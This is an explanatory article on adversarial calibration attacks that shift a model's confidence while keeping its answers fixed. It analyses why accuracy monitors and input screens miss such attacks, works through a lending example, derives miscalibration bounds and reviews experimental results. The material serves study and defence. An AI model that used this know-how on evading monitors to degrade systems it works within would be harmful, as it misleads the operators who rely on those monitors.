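# Why attacks on a model's confidence are harder to notice than attacks on its answers

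## Attacking the answer and attacking the confidence

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a deliberate change, usually a small one to the input, that makes the model's output wrong in a way that suits the attacker. Most research on these attacks is about wrong answers, such as an image classifier labeling a photograph of a cat "dog". But many models also report their confidence in each answer, a number that should show how likely the answer is to be right. An attacker can target that number without changing the answer.

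Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, built an attack on the confidence of image classifiers. It made the classifiers more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, and they argued that it would avoid suspicion because it did not reduce accuracy. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, also describe such attacks as insidious and hard to detect.

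### Where confidence comes from

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It computes a score for each class, which can be any number, and turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score of class $k$. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to 1. If a photograph scores 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "dog" and 0.1 for "toad", the probabilities are 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The classifier's answer is the class with the largest probability, in this case "cat", and its confidence is that probability, 0.66.

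Language models write text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, computing a probability for every token that could come next. For a multiple-choice question, this works much like a classifier. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model rebuilt to return one probability per option. In its example of a damaged parcel, the model returns 0.64 for refund, 0.21 for replace, 0.11 for escalate and 0.04 for ask for more information, so the answer is "refund" and the confidence is 0.64. If the answer is free text, one can get a confidence by combining the probabilities of its tokens, for instance by taking their geometric mean.

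The other common method is to ask. A prompt requests an answer together with a percentage, and the model writes something like "B, 80%". This is verbal confidence. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, point out its practical appeal, which is that many leading models give outsiders no access to their internals, so the text is all there is to work with. (*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026), a benchmark for medical consultation, adds a third family of methods, which sample several answers to one question and measure how far they agree.)

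Different ways of measuring a model's confidence can give very different readings for the same answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open language models on four question-answering datasets. They kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it when measuring its token probabilities. The average confidence was 0.149 when the answers followed a bare question and 0.732 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them. A language model's confidence therefore depends on how it is measured, and an attack that changes one reading may not change another.

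### Calibration

A confidence of 0.8 is useful if answers at 0.8 turn out right about 80% of the time. That match between confidence and correctness is calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the model's answer, $Y$ the correct one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. The definition is about many cases. A single forecast of a 70% chance of rain cannot be calibrated or miscalibrated by itself, and only a run of such forecasts shows whether it rained on roughly 70% of the days.

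The usual yardstick is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into groups ("bins") of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of answers. Take ten answers, eight of them right, with confidences that fall into three bins:

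| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 |
| 0.75 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.4 × 0.00 = 0.00 |
| 0.55 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 |

The ECE is 0.03, which is good. Allahyar and colleagues' largest model has an ECE of 0.021 on a public leaderboard's hidden questions. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) measured the verbal confidence of eleven small models on two question sets and found ECEs from 0.023 to 0.687 before any correction.

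Accuracy and calibration are separate properties. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of a model that is shown ten pictures, seven of them of cats, and answers "cat" every time with confidence 0.7. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but it has learned nothing about telling animals apart. A model can also be right nearly always and attach useless confidence numbers to its answers. ECE has known weaknesses, such as its dependence on how the bins are drawn, and other measures exist, but Pavlovic notes that they all require the correct answers.

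### What people use confidence for

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied an older idea, the reject option, to neural networks. In this approach, called selective prediction, a system acts on answers whose confidence exceeds a threshold and holds back the rest. Two numbers describe how well it works. Coverage is the share of answers above the threshold, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. Galil and El-Yaniv describe an image classifier that is right about 95% of the time overall. With a threshold that accepts its most confident 80% of images, it is right on 99.5% of them. Of the ten answers above, four exceed a threshold of 0.9, and all four are correct.

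What happens to the rest varies. The system may abstain and give no answer. Allahyar and colleagues separate this from a design in which "I don't know" is one of the options the model can pick. In that design, abstaining is itself an answer, so an attack that leaves answers unchanged cannot affect it. Such an attack can still change whether the system abstains if the application applies a confidence threshold afterwards.

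A system can also refer a case to a person. Guo and colleagues mention disease-diagnosis networks that should hand control to a doctor when confidence is low. Verbal confidence may be a weak basis for this even without an attacker. Shen looked for confidence thresholds that would, with 95% certainty, keep the error rate among accepted answers to 20% or less, and found one for only three of 22 combinations of model and question set.

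In the remaining use, a reader decides how far to trust an answer by how sure it sounds, without applying a threshold. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed bilingual participants the opening words of an AI's reply to a hard trivia question, such as "I think it's", and let them choose between relying on the reply and looking the answer up. Participants relied heavily on strongly worded replies in every language tested, yet about 15% of the strongly worded answers from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, were wrong.

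### Crossing the boundary, or stopping short of it

A model divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each answer, like a map. The line where two answers tie for the largest probability is a decision boundary. The model gives low confidence to inputs near this line and high confidence to inputs far from it.

A misclassification attack pushes an input across the line between two answers. Suppose a faint change to the pixels of the cat photograph lowers the score for "cat" from 2.0 to 0.9 and leaves the other scores unchanged. The probability of "cat" falls from 0.66 to 0.39, below the 0.43 for "dog", so the answer becomes "dog". A confidence attack also moves the input but keeps it on the same side of the line. If the score for "cat" falls only to 1.2, the answer is still "cat", but its probability drops to 0.46. If the score rises to 4.0, the answer is still "cat", and its probability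 rises to 0.93.

Obadinma and colleagues write this down as an optimisation problem with two constraints. The altered input $\tilde{x}$ must stay within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the original $x$, and the predicted label must not change:

$$\|\tilde{x} - x\| < \epsilon, \qquad \hat{y}(\tilde{x}) = \hat{y}(x)$$

Within those limits they define four variants.

- The underconfidence attack shrinks the lead of the top class over the runner-up.
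- The overconfidence attack pushes the probability of the top class towards 1.
- The maximum miscalibration attack lowers confidence in correct answers and raises it in wrong ones. The attacker therefore has to know which answers are correct, and Galil and El-Yaniv, whose attack works the same way, concede that this makes it harder to use on a large scale.
- The random confidence attack draws a target confidence for each input by chance and pushes up or down to reach it. The resulting numbers look more ordinary than those of the other variants and mean very little.

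*The Confidence Trap* (2026) extends the underconfidence and overconfidence attacks to models that classify the nodes of a network. The attacker changes links between nodes rather than pixels in an image, and the predicted label must again stay the same.

Applied to the ten answers from before, with 0.55 as the lowest confidence the attacker can reach and 0.95 as the highest, the three directed variants look like this:

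| | Accuracy | ECE | Answers above 0.9 | Wrong among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 80% | 0.03 | 4 | 0 |
| Underconfidence | 80% | 0.25 | 0 | none to count |
| Overconfidence | 80% | 0.15 | 10 | 2 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 80% | 0.55 | 2 | 2 |

The accuracy column doesn't change. The last two columns show the harm, which differs in kind. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) classes underconfidence as a threat to a system's availability, because people stop using its outputs or waste time rechecking them, as a doctor might with a correct tumour diagnosis. It classes overconfidence as a threat to integrity, because bad outputs pass as good ones. Its example is a crowd-counting tool that undercounts in poor light without reporting any uncertainty, so the police officers using it underestimate a dangerous crush.

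The map with its boundaries describes softmax confidence but not verbal confidence. With softmax probabilities, the answer and the confidence come from the same list of numbers, so an attacker who pushes the top probability down far enough must flip the answer. When a language model writes "B, 80%", the letter and the percentage are separate pieces of text. Obadinma and Zhu observe that the percentage can in principle fall to any level while the letter stays the same. The letter could also change while the percentage stays high.

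### Same answers or same accuracy

An attack that satisfies the label constraint is answer-preserving, meaning that every answer stays the same. An accuracy-preserving attack meets a weaker condition, that the share of correct answers stays the same. Suppose an attack on the ten answers makes one right answer wrong and one wrong answer right. Eight are right both before and after, so a chart of accuracy over time stays flat. But anyone who compares the old and new outputs line by line will find the two changed answers, and one user now has a wrong answer instead of a right one.

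An attack that leaves every answer unchanged also leaves accuracy unchanged, but accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. Papers do not always distinguish the two conditions. Galil and El-Yaniv's title mentions only unharmed accuracy, but their procedure meets the stricter condition by discarding any change that alters an input's predicted label. Ledda and colleagues define their attack as targeting the uncertainty estimate "regardless of the correctness of the prediction", which guarantees neither condition. Obadinma and Zhu search for rewordings that keep a prompt's meaning but lower the model's verbal confidence. They do not constrain the answer, and they report that it frequently changes. Evidence that one of these attacks goes unnoticed therefore may not apply to the others.

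### Who is looking

Whether an attack is stealthy depends on who is watching. Galil and El-Yaniv had two observers in mind, a company that monitors its model's accuracy and a commercial service that screens inputs for tampering, but there are four worth distinguishing.

- Someone with correct labels can compute accuracy and, given enough cases, ECE. Under an answer-preserving attack the accuracy figure shows nothing. The same labelled cases will expose a large shift in calibration to anyone who does the second calculation.
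- Someone who sees only confidences, such as an engineer with a dashboard or the staff who receive referred cases, cannot say whether any answer is right but can see the numbers drift. In the table above, the underconfidence attack empties the group above 0.9, which would be hard to miss. Subtler shifts may pass.
- Someone who inspects inputs, by eye or with a detector (a program that tries to tell attacked inputs from ordinary ones), depends on the traces that the change leaves in the input or in the model's internal processing of it.
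- A user who sees one answer may know enough to recognise a wrong one. A stated 80% that ought to have been 60% offers nothing to recognise, because a right answer and a wrong answer are both compatible with either number.

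## What follows from the definitions

Galil and El-Yaniv supported their claim that attacks on confidence are hard to notice with the example of a company that uses a model to decide on loans. The company lends to applicants who the model predicts will repay, provided the model's confidence exceeds a threshold that suits the company's tolerance for risk. An attacker wants to bankrupt the company by getting it to lend to as many future defaulters as possible.

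The company expects something like this and has two defences, a monitor on the model's accuracy and a commercial "AI firewall" that screens inputs. Both could detect a misclassification attack, because accuracy falls and the inputs have to change enough to cross a decision boundary. A confidence attack does not affect accuracy, and Galil and El-Yaniv argue that it needs smaller changes to the inputs. They add that an input pushed just over the boundary is still close to it. The model may then have little confidence in its wrong answer, and the company's confidence threshold could stop the loan even if both defences had failed.

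The claim about accuracy has a short proof, but the proof depends on a condition that a lender does not meet. The claim about smaller changes is right for attacks that lower confidence and doubtful for attacks that raise it.

### Why the accuracy alarm stays silent

Accuracy depends on two lists, the model's answers and the correct ones:

$$\text{acc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat{y}(x_i) = y_i\bigr]$$

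The bracket is 1 when the answer $\hat{y}(x_i)$ matches the label $y_i$ and 0 otherwise, regardless of the model's confidence. Under an answer-preserving attack, the model gives each altered input $\tilde{x}_i$ the same answer as the original $x_i$, so every term in the sum stays the same, and so does the total.

The same holds for any alarm that uses only those two lists, however sophisticated. An alarm is a rule that takes answers and labels and returns "fire" or "stay silent", so the same lists produce the same output. The alarm therefore fires exactly as often during an attack as it would have without one. If it goes off by chance in one week out of fifty, it will also go off in one attacked week out of fifty, and would catch the attacker only by luck. Collecting more cases or breaking down errors by class doesn't help.

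An attack that is merely accuracy-preserving has less cover, since a breakdown by class may show the changed answers.

The proof also explains why certification, a well-known defence, does not prevent attacks on confidence. Certification methods guarantee that no change to the input below a certain size can alter a model's answer, which protects accuracy. Every attack below that size therefore preserves the answer, but the guarantee does not limit how far the attack can change the model's confidence. *CalCErt* (2026), a work on medical images, notes that existing guarantees focus almost exclusively on the predicted class and do not cover confidence. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024) apply the point to the lender in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*. Certification can protect its predictions of default, and a further certificate can limit how far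 the confidence for each customer moves, but the lender still would not know how far confidence and accuracy could diverge across all its customers. Both works also compute worst-case limits for calibration error.

The proof assumes that the alarm receives labels for the same cases with and without the attack. This holds for a test set, or for a random sample that someone checks by hand, but not when which cases get labels depends on the model's confidence.

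### Does a confidence attack need a smaller change?

The argument works for attacks that lower confidence. If a change of a certain size flips an answer, a slightly smaller change along the same path leaves the input just short of the boundary, where confidence is close to its lowest. Galil and El-Yaniv add that a confidence attack can partly succeed. It does some damage as soon as one wrong answer receives higher confidence than one right answer, whereas a misclassification attack that stops short of the boundary has failed.

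Their measurements show how much the same-answer rule restrains the attacker. At the largest setting, an attacker without inside knowledge of the model could change pixel intensities by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average change that left the answer the same was between 0.021 and 0.029, about half the limit.

An attacker who raises confidence, by contrast, moves away from the boundary, so the boundary sets no limit on the distance. In the earlier photograph, "cat" leads "dog" by 2.0 to 1.0. If the attacker changes only the cat score, they have to lower it by a little over 1.0 to turn the answer into "dog", but raise it by about 2.3 to increase the confidence in "cat" from 0.66 to 0.95. The softmax flattens out near 1, so each further point of confidence requires a larger increase in the score than the last.

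A large shift in a confidence score may take only a small change to the image. But Obadinma and colleagues found that raising confidence takes more queries to the model than lowering it. They started from images near 90% confidence, tried to move the confidence ten points up or down, and counted the queries each attack needed. For one image classifier (a vision transformer, on a standard set of 100 object types), lowering took 20 queries on average and raising took 884. This matters for the lending example, where the attacker has to raise the model's confidence in bad applicants to get them past the threshold.

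The remark about low confidence just beyond the boundary applies only to the misclassification attack that makes the smallest change. An attacker who accepts a larger change can push the input deep into the wrong region, where confidence is high again. How much easier the larger change is to detect depends on the firewall, and finding out requires tests with actual detectors because the definitions don't determine it.

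### What one case can reveal

A single outcome can refute an answer, but it can refute a confidence only if that confidence is 0 or 1. Any value in between is consistent with the answer being right or wrong.

A single outcome gives some evidence of whether a model's confidence has been altered. Suppose the confidence should be 0.6 and an attacker has raised it to 0.8. A wrong answer is twice as likely under the true figure as under the false one (0.4 against 0.2), so it should make an observer slightly suspicious. A right answer, which the observer will see 60% of the time, is mild evidence for the false figure.

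Philosophers and statisticians have long disagreed about whether the probability of a single event can be measured. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, say that it cannot, because each such event yields at most one outcome. They compare a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain with one where God chose half of the days at random before the start of time, and it is certain to rain on those days and certain to stay dry on the others. Nobody could tell these worlds apart from a record of rainfall. But we can use a record to refute a forecaster if their average forecast for some large group of days disagrees with how often it rained on those days.

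*Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) proves a similar result for forecasters that always give the same forecast for the same input. When inputs practically never repeat, no test on a finite set of cases can correctly decide whether such a forecaster is calibrated case by case, except under trivially loose standards.

People still act on single forecasts. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) gives the example of the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors put her risk of breast cancer at 87%, a number that presumably came from data on women with a particular genetic mutation. The paper suggests judging policies instead of single actions, and adds that good calibration in the past gives some reason to trust the next prediction. An attack removes that reason without changing the record of past predictions, because that record was made with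 untampered inputs and doesn't show how reliable the model is on a tampered one.

So the two kinds of attack differ at the level of a single case, but the difference has limits for both kinds.

People can recognise a wrong answer only if they know the right one. When a model predicts that an applicant will repay a loan, nobody can check the prediction yet, so a misclassification attack is as invisible as a confidence attack. Even once the correct label is known, a single error doesn't show that the model was attacked, because a model with 90% accuracy is wrong in about one case in ten anyway. It takes a run of errors to suggest an attack.

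A defender who has the clean input can detect a confidence attack from a single case. Suppose a hospital keeps the original scan and the model receives a tampered copy. The hospital could run the model on both and see the confidence drop, for example from 0.66 to 0.46, without knowing the correct label. The same comparison would reveal a flipped answer. This works if the tampering happens between the defender's archive and the model. If the attacker supplies the input, as a loan applicant would, the defender has no clean version to compare.

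### Two attacks on a thousand answers

A constructed example shows what can be seen across many answers. A model gives 1,000 answers. It gives 800 of them at confidence 0.95 and gets 760 right. It gives the other 200 at confidence 0.70 and gets 140 right. Confidence equals accuracy in both groups, so the ECE is 0. Overall accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.90.

Attack A lowers every confidence by 0.20 and changes no answer. (There have to be at least three possible answers, so that one with a probability of 0.50 can still be ahead of the rest.)

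Attack B changes only 120 of the 1,000 confidences. It raises the confidence to 0.95 on the 60 wrong answers that were at 0.70, and lowers it to 0.70 on 60 right answers that were at 0.95.

| | No attack | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Mean confidence | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Upper group | 800 at 0.95 | 800 at 0.75 | 800 at 0.95 |
| Wrong in upper group | 40 (5%) | 40 (5%) | 100 (12.5%) |
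| Lower group | 200 at 0.70 | 200 at 0.50 | 200 at 0.70 |
| Wrong in lower group | 60 (30%) | 60 (30%) | 0 (0%) |
| ECE | 0 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Under attack A, both groups have a gap of 0.20 between accuracy and confidence, so the ECE is 0.20. Under attack B, the upper group has an accuracy of 0.875 and a confidence of 0.95, a gap of 0.075, and the lower group has an accuracy of 1.00 and a confidence of 0.70, a gap of 0.30. Weighting these gaps by group size gives an ECE of 0.8 × 0.075 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.12.

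Only accuracy checks miss Attack A. Anyone with a chart of the model's average confidence would see it fall from 0.90 to 0.70, without needing labels. *The Confidence Trap* warns that a model under attack "appears healthy on paper" while organisations fall back on costly human review, but a growing number of cases for review is itself a symptom, and managers tend to notice the cost. Nobody would notice the change in the average if the attacker targeted only a few cases, because lowering ten confidences out of 1,000 by 0.20 moves it by only 0.002.

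Some attackers may want to be noticed. Emde and colleagues point out that operators of safety-critical systems monitor calibration as well as accuracy, and may take a model out of service when either looks abnormal. An attack like A could force a shutdown without causing any wrong answers.

Attack B is harder to see because it leaves the histogram of confidences unchanged, with 800 answers at 0.95 and 200 at 0.70 both before and after. Any alarm based on that histogram (its mean, its spread, the share of answers above a threshold) gives the same result as before, for the same reason as with accuracy. But if most of the 60 raised answers concern one region or one type of loan, a separate chart for that group would show a bulge. To avoid this, the attacker has to raise and lower equal numbers of answers within every group the defender might chart.

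Like the maximum miscalibration attack, attack B requires the attacker to know which answers are right. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that a second accurate model could replace that knowledge. They also describe an attacker who ignores whether answers are right and raises confidence in every "approve" and lowers it in every "reject". Suppose all 1,000 answers in the example are "this applicant will repay", and the company lends when confidence reaches 0.95. Raising every applicant's confidence to 0.95 gets all 100 future defaulters a loan, as many as attack B does. But the company then makes 1,000 loans instead of 800, and it can detect that increase without any labels.

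An attacker can also preserve the histogram with a cruder swap, without knowing which answers are right. The attacker raises the confidence of all 200 answers in the lower group from 0.70 to 0.95 and lowers 200 others, picked at random from the upper group, to 0.70. The upper group then contains about 90 wrong answers out of 800, or 11%, and the ECE is about 0.10, which is nearly as harmful as attack B. However, the attacker has to see the model's confidences and alter 400 inputs instead of 120, which gives anyone who inspects inputs more than three times as many chances to notice the attack.

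### What a lender gets to see

In the example, an accuracy check covers all 1,000 answers, but a lender cannot run such a check. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that banks never learn whether the people they turned down would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because earlier decisions determine which cases get a label.

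*Hidden Tails* (2026) uses public files on 390,644 loan applications from 2012. The outcome is known for 53,367 issued loans, about one in seven applications, and 8,644 of those loans ended in default. More than half of the applicants had a credit score below 660 or no usable score, and the files contain no issued loans to anyone in either group. Lenders sometimes fill in the missing outcomes with "reject inference", which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes as imputing them from the cases with known outcomes. An overall accuracy figure based on these estimates is partly a guess.

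The argument about accuracy is weaker in Galil and El-Yaniv's own example, because a company that lends at 0.95 learns the outcomes of only the 800 upper cases. Attack B lowers the share of those loans that are repaid from 95% to 87.5%, and defaults rise from 40 to 100. The company can therefore see its accuracy among granted loans drop by 7.5 points. The 200 applicants in the lower group would all have repaid, which would have offset the drop, but the company turned them away and will never learn this.

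An accuracy monitor built on a lender's real outcomes would therefore detect attack B, but only once borrowers have started to default. The invariance proof is sound, and it applies to systems that get labels regardless of confidence, such as an image classifier with a random audit. When confidence determines which cases get labels, the attack changes the sample used to measure accuracy. Accuracy over all cases stays the same, but nobody observes it because some cases have no labels.

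### How large the miscalibration can get

Suppose a model picks one of $K$ classes and is right in a share $q$ of cases. Its confidence in its answer must lie between $1/K$ and 1, since the probabilities add up to 1 and the model picks the most probable class. These limits are enough to work out the largest ECE that each attack can cause.

It helps to write ECE case by case. Let $c_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $z_i$ be its confidence. Then

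$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m}\Bigl|\sum_{i \in B_m}(c_i - z_i)\Bigr|$$

An underconfidence attack on the whole model leaves accuracy above confidence in every bin. All the inner sums in the ECE formula are then positive, so the absolute values have no effect and ECE equals accuracy minus mean confidence, $q - \bar{z}$. The lowest possible mean confidence is $1/K$, so the largest ECE is $q - 1/K$, as long as $q$ is above $1/K$. A real attack can approach this value but not reach it, because all classes tie when confidence is exactly $1/K$.

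An overconfidence attack leaves confidence above accuracy in every bin. The ECE then equals mean confidence minus accuracy, $\bar{z} - q$. Since mean confidence cannot exceed 1, the ECE is at most $1 - q$.

For the maximum miscalibration attack, Obadinma and colleagues prove a limit of $1 - q/K$. The attacker pushes all wrong answers to confidence 1, where each is off by 1, and all right answers to $1/K$, where each is off by $1 - 1/K$. Weighted by their shares, this gives

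$$(1-q)\cdot 1 + q\Bigl(1-\frac{1}{K}\Bigr) = 1 - \frac{q}{K}$$

No attack that keeps the answers unchanged can produce a higher ECE than this one. Errors in opposite directions within a bin partly cancel, so the ECE is never larger than the average of the individual gaps $|c_i - z_i|$. This attack makes every gap as large as possible.

With ten classes, the three limits look like this:

| Accuracy | Underconfidence | Overconfidence | Maximum miscalibration |
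|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

These values are ceilings for an attacker who can move every confidence as far as is mathematically possible, and measured attacks mostly stay well below them. An attack's objective also affects how close it gets. *The Confidence Trap* objects that the underconfidence attack of Obadinma and colleagues can end with the top two classes tied while both are still far above $1/K$. If they tie near 0.5, a model with 90% accuracy has an ECE of about 0.40, half the ceiling in the table. *The Confidence Trap* therefore uses an objective that pulls all the probabilities towards equality.

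If the attacker can make only small changes, each confidence stays within a narrower range, so the largest ECE the attacker can cause is lower. Emde and colleagues define the worst case for a given size of change as the largest ECE that any combination of such changes could produce. This is hard to compute because a slight shift can move an answer into another bin, where its error may cancel against different errors. They treat it as an assignment problem, in which answers are distributed over bins, and solve it approximately.

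A calibrated model starts with a mean confidence equal to its accuracy. If a one-directional attack then leaves every bin underconfident, or every bin overconfident, the ECE equals the change in mean confidence. Attack A, for example, lowers mean confidence by 0.20 and produces an ECE of 0.20. Anyone who charts mean confidence can therefore see the effect of such an attack.

An attack in both directions is an exception to this rule only if the attacker limits its strength. At full strength, the maximum miscalibration attack on a ten-class model with 90% accuracy produces an ECE of 0.91, but it also lowers the mean confidence from 0.90 to 0.19 because it reduces confidence in every correct answer. Attack B leaves the histogram unchanged and produces an ECE of 0.12.

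### Are more accurate models more vulnerable?

*The Confidence Trap* includes a theorem about models that classify the nodes of a network. It gives the ECE after an ideal attack as

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{under}} = q - \frac{1}{K}, \qquad \text{ECE}_{\text{over}} = \frac{(K-2)\,q + 1}{K}$$

Here "ideal" means that the underconfidence attack lowers every top probability to $1/K$ and the overconfidence attack raises every one to 1, without changing any answers. Accuracy must be at least $1/K$, the level of random guessing. Since both expressions grow with $q$, *The Confidence Trap* concludes that better models are more vulnerable to calibration attacks. This appears to contradict the limit for maximum miscalibration, $1 - q/K$, which shrinks as $q$ grows.

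The underconfidence formula derived above is compatible with $1 - q/K$, the ceiling for an attacker who can choose whether to raise or lower confidence on each answer. An attacker who can only lower confidence does harm through right answers, because low confidence is roughly appropriate for wrong ones. The more often a model is right, the more harm this attacker can do. An attacker who can choose the direction does harm through both kinds of answer, and slightly more through a wrong answer (off by 1) than through a right one (off by $1 - 1/K$). Higher accuracy therefore lowers the ceiling slightly. With ten classes, going from 60% to 99% accuracy takes it from 0.94 to 0.90.

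The overconfidence formula is wrong. If a model is always right with confidence 1, an overconfidence attack has nothing left to change and the ECE is 0, but the formula gives $1 - 1/K$, which is 0.90 for ten classes. With two classes, it gives 0.50 regardless of accuracy.

The error is in the proof, which uses a version of ECE that goes class by class. For each class $k$, it compares the probability that the model gave to $k$ with how often $k$ was the true label. After the attack, all the nodes that the model assigned to other classes have a probability of 0 for $k$, so the proof needs to count how many of them truly belong to $k$. It counts how many of them the model classified correctly, and those belong to other classes. With the right count, the result is $2(1-q)/K$, which falls as accuracy rises, just as the ordinary value $1 - q$ does. (The underconfidence half of the proof quietly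 switches to ordinary accuracy, which is why its result is correct for ordinary ECE.)

The experiments in *The Confidence Trap* fit the corrected version better. For any model that is right at least half the time, the published formula predicts an ECE of 0.50 or more after an overconfidence attack, but the measured values are between 0.018 and 0.088. Obadinma and colleagues also say that overconfidence attacks do more harm to less accurate models.

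*The Confidence Trap* also draws the corollary that, at equal accuracy, a task with more classes is more vulnerable. This is right for underconfidence, because $1/K$ shrinks as the number of classes grows, leaving more room to lower confidence. It doesn't hold for overconfidence, because $1 - q$ doesn't depend on the number of classes.

The valid part of the theorem is therefore narrower than its summary suggests. An attack that lowers confidence can do more damage to an accurate model than to a less accurate one, and it is also the attack that moves the mean confidence most. The theorem assumes that the attack always reaches its limit, so it doesn't show whether accurate models are easier to push to that limit.

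## Experiments that move confidence and hold the label fixed

The upper bounds calculated above ignore two constraints on a real attacker, who can make only small changes to the input and may flip the answer by accident. Experiments published between 2021 and 2026 measured how much damage an attacker can still do under those constraints. The damage was severe for undefended image classifiers and much smaller for models that classify the nodes of a network. Some of the experiments kept the answers fixed less strictly than their descriptions suggest.

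### Reversing the ranking

In 2021 Galil and El-Yaniv attacked five image classifiers that were widely used at the time (ResNet50, EfficientNetB0, MobileNetV2, DenseNet161 and VGG16). They used the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The classifiers labeled 72% to 78% of these images correctly. The attack alters an image to lower the classifier's confidence if its answer is right and raise it if the answer is wrong. If the altered image gets a different label, the attack halves the change and tries again, up to 15 times. If the label still changes, the attack leaves the original image unaltered.

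They measured the damage with the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the selective risk averaged over all possible thresholds. A low value means that a stricter threshold removes mistakes. If confidence had no connection with correctness, the error rate would be the same at every threshold, and the AURC would equal the overall error rate $e$. In the worst possible order, every wrong answer ranks above every right one. A user who accepts a share of answers smaller than $e$ then gets only errors, and a user who accepts a larger share $c$ gets an error rate of $e/c$. Averaging over all shares gives

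$$\text{AURC}_{\max} = e + e\ln\frac{1}{e}$$

The table compares the measured values with both reference points. The "outsider" sees only the model's labels and prepares the changes using ten ResNet50 models of their own, while the "insider" has the model itself. Each size is the largest allowed change in pixel intensity, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | EfficientNetB0 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with and without attack | 77.67% | 76.01% |
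| AURC, no attack | 0.069 | 0.070 |
| Outsider, 0.0005 | 0.079 | 0.142 |
| Outsider, 0.005 | 0.185 | 0.437 |
| Outsider, 0.05 | 0.301 | 0.457 |
| Insider, 0.005 | 0.553 | 0.555 |
| Confidence unrelated to correctness | 0.223 | 0.240 |
| Worst possible order | 0.558 | 0.582 |

The insider brought EfficientNetB0's ranking of its answers by confidence within 1% of the worst possible order. A user who accepted only the most confident fifth of its answers would have received almost only errors. In one example, the attacked model was more confident when it mistook a pair of binoculars for a tank than when it correctly identified a real tank.

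The outsider's results are more mixed. The ResNet50 column makes the attack look stronger than it is, because the outsider prepared it on models of the same design. Against EfficientNetB0, a change of 0.005 still left the ranking slightly better than chance, and only the largest change made it worse than chance. An ordinary 8-bit image file stores intensities in steps of about 0.004, so a change of 0.0005 would mostly disappear when the attacker saved the picture.

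Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked three other ways of getting a confidence:

- An ensemble averages the probabilities of several separately trained models. With five ResNet50s, the outsider's largest change raised the AURC from 0.064 to 0.291 when prepared on other designs, and to 0.381 when prepared on ResNet50s. Larger ensembles held up better than smaller ones.
- Monte Carlo dropout runs one model many times with random parts switched off and combines the results. For MobileNetV2 with 30 runs, the AURC rose from 0.095 to 0.275. Accuracy shifted by up to 0.14 percentage points in these tests because the runs are random, so a few answers did change.
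- SelectiveNet has a separate output, trained to decide which answers to hold back. The insider attacked it on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. One version accepted 64.8% of the pictures, and the error rate among those rose from 0.12% to 7.96%, with overall accuracy still at 94.83%. If every one of the model's mistakes had been among the accepted answers, the rate would have been 7.98%.

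### Calibration on photographs and traffic signs

Obadinma and colleagues measured calibration instead of ranking. They attacked a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), a more recent design, on two sets of everyday-object images (CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101) and one of German traffic signs. Each test used 500 images, with changes capped at 0.05 and attacks capped at 1,000 steps. The attacker could see the model's probabilities but not its internals.

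| Model and images | Accuracy | ECE, no attack | Under-confidence | Over-confidence | Maximum miscalibration | Random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.606 | 0.558 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 0.966 | 0.035 | 0.361 | 0.028 | 0.397 | 0.344 |
| ResNet-50, traffic signs | 0.972 | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.419 | 0.399 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.935 | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.616 | 0.549 |
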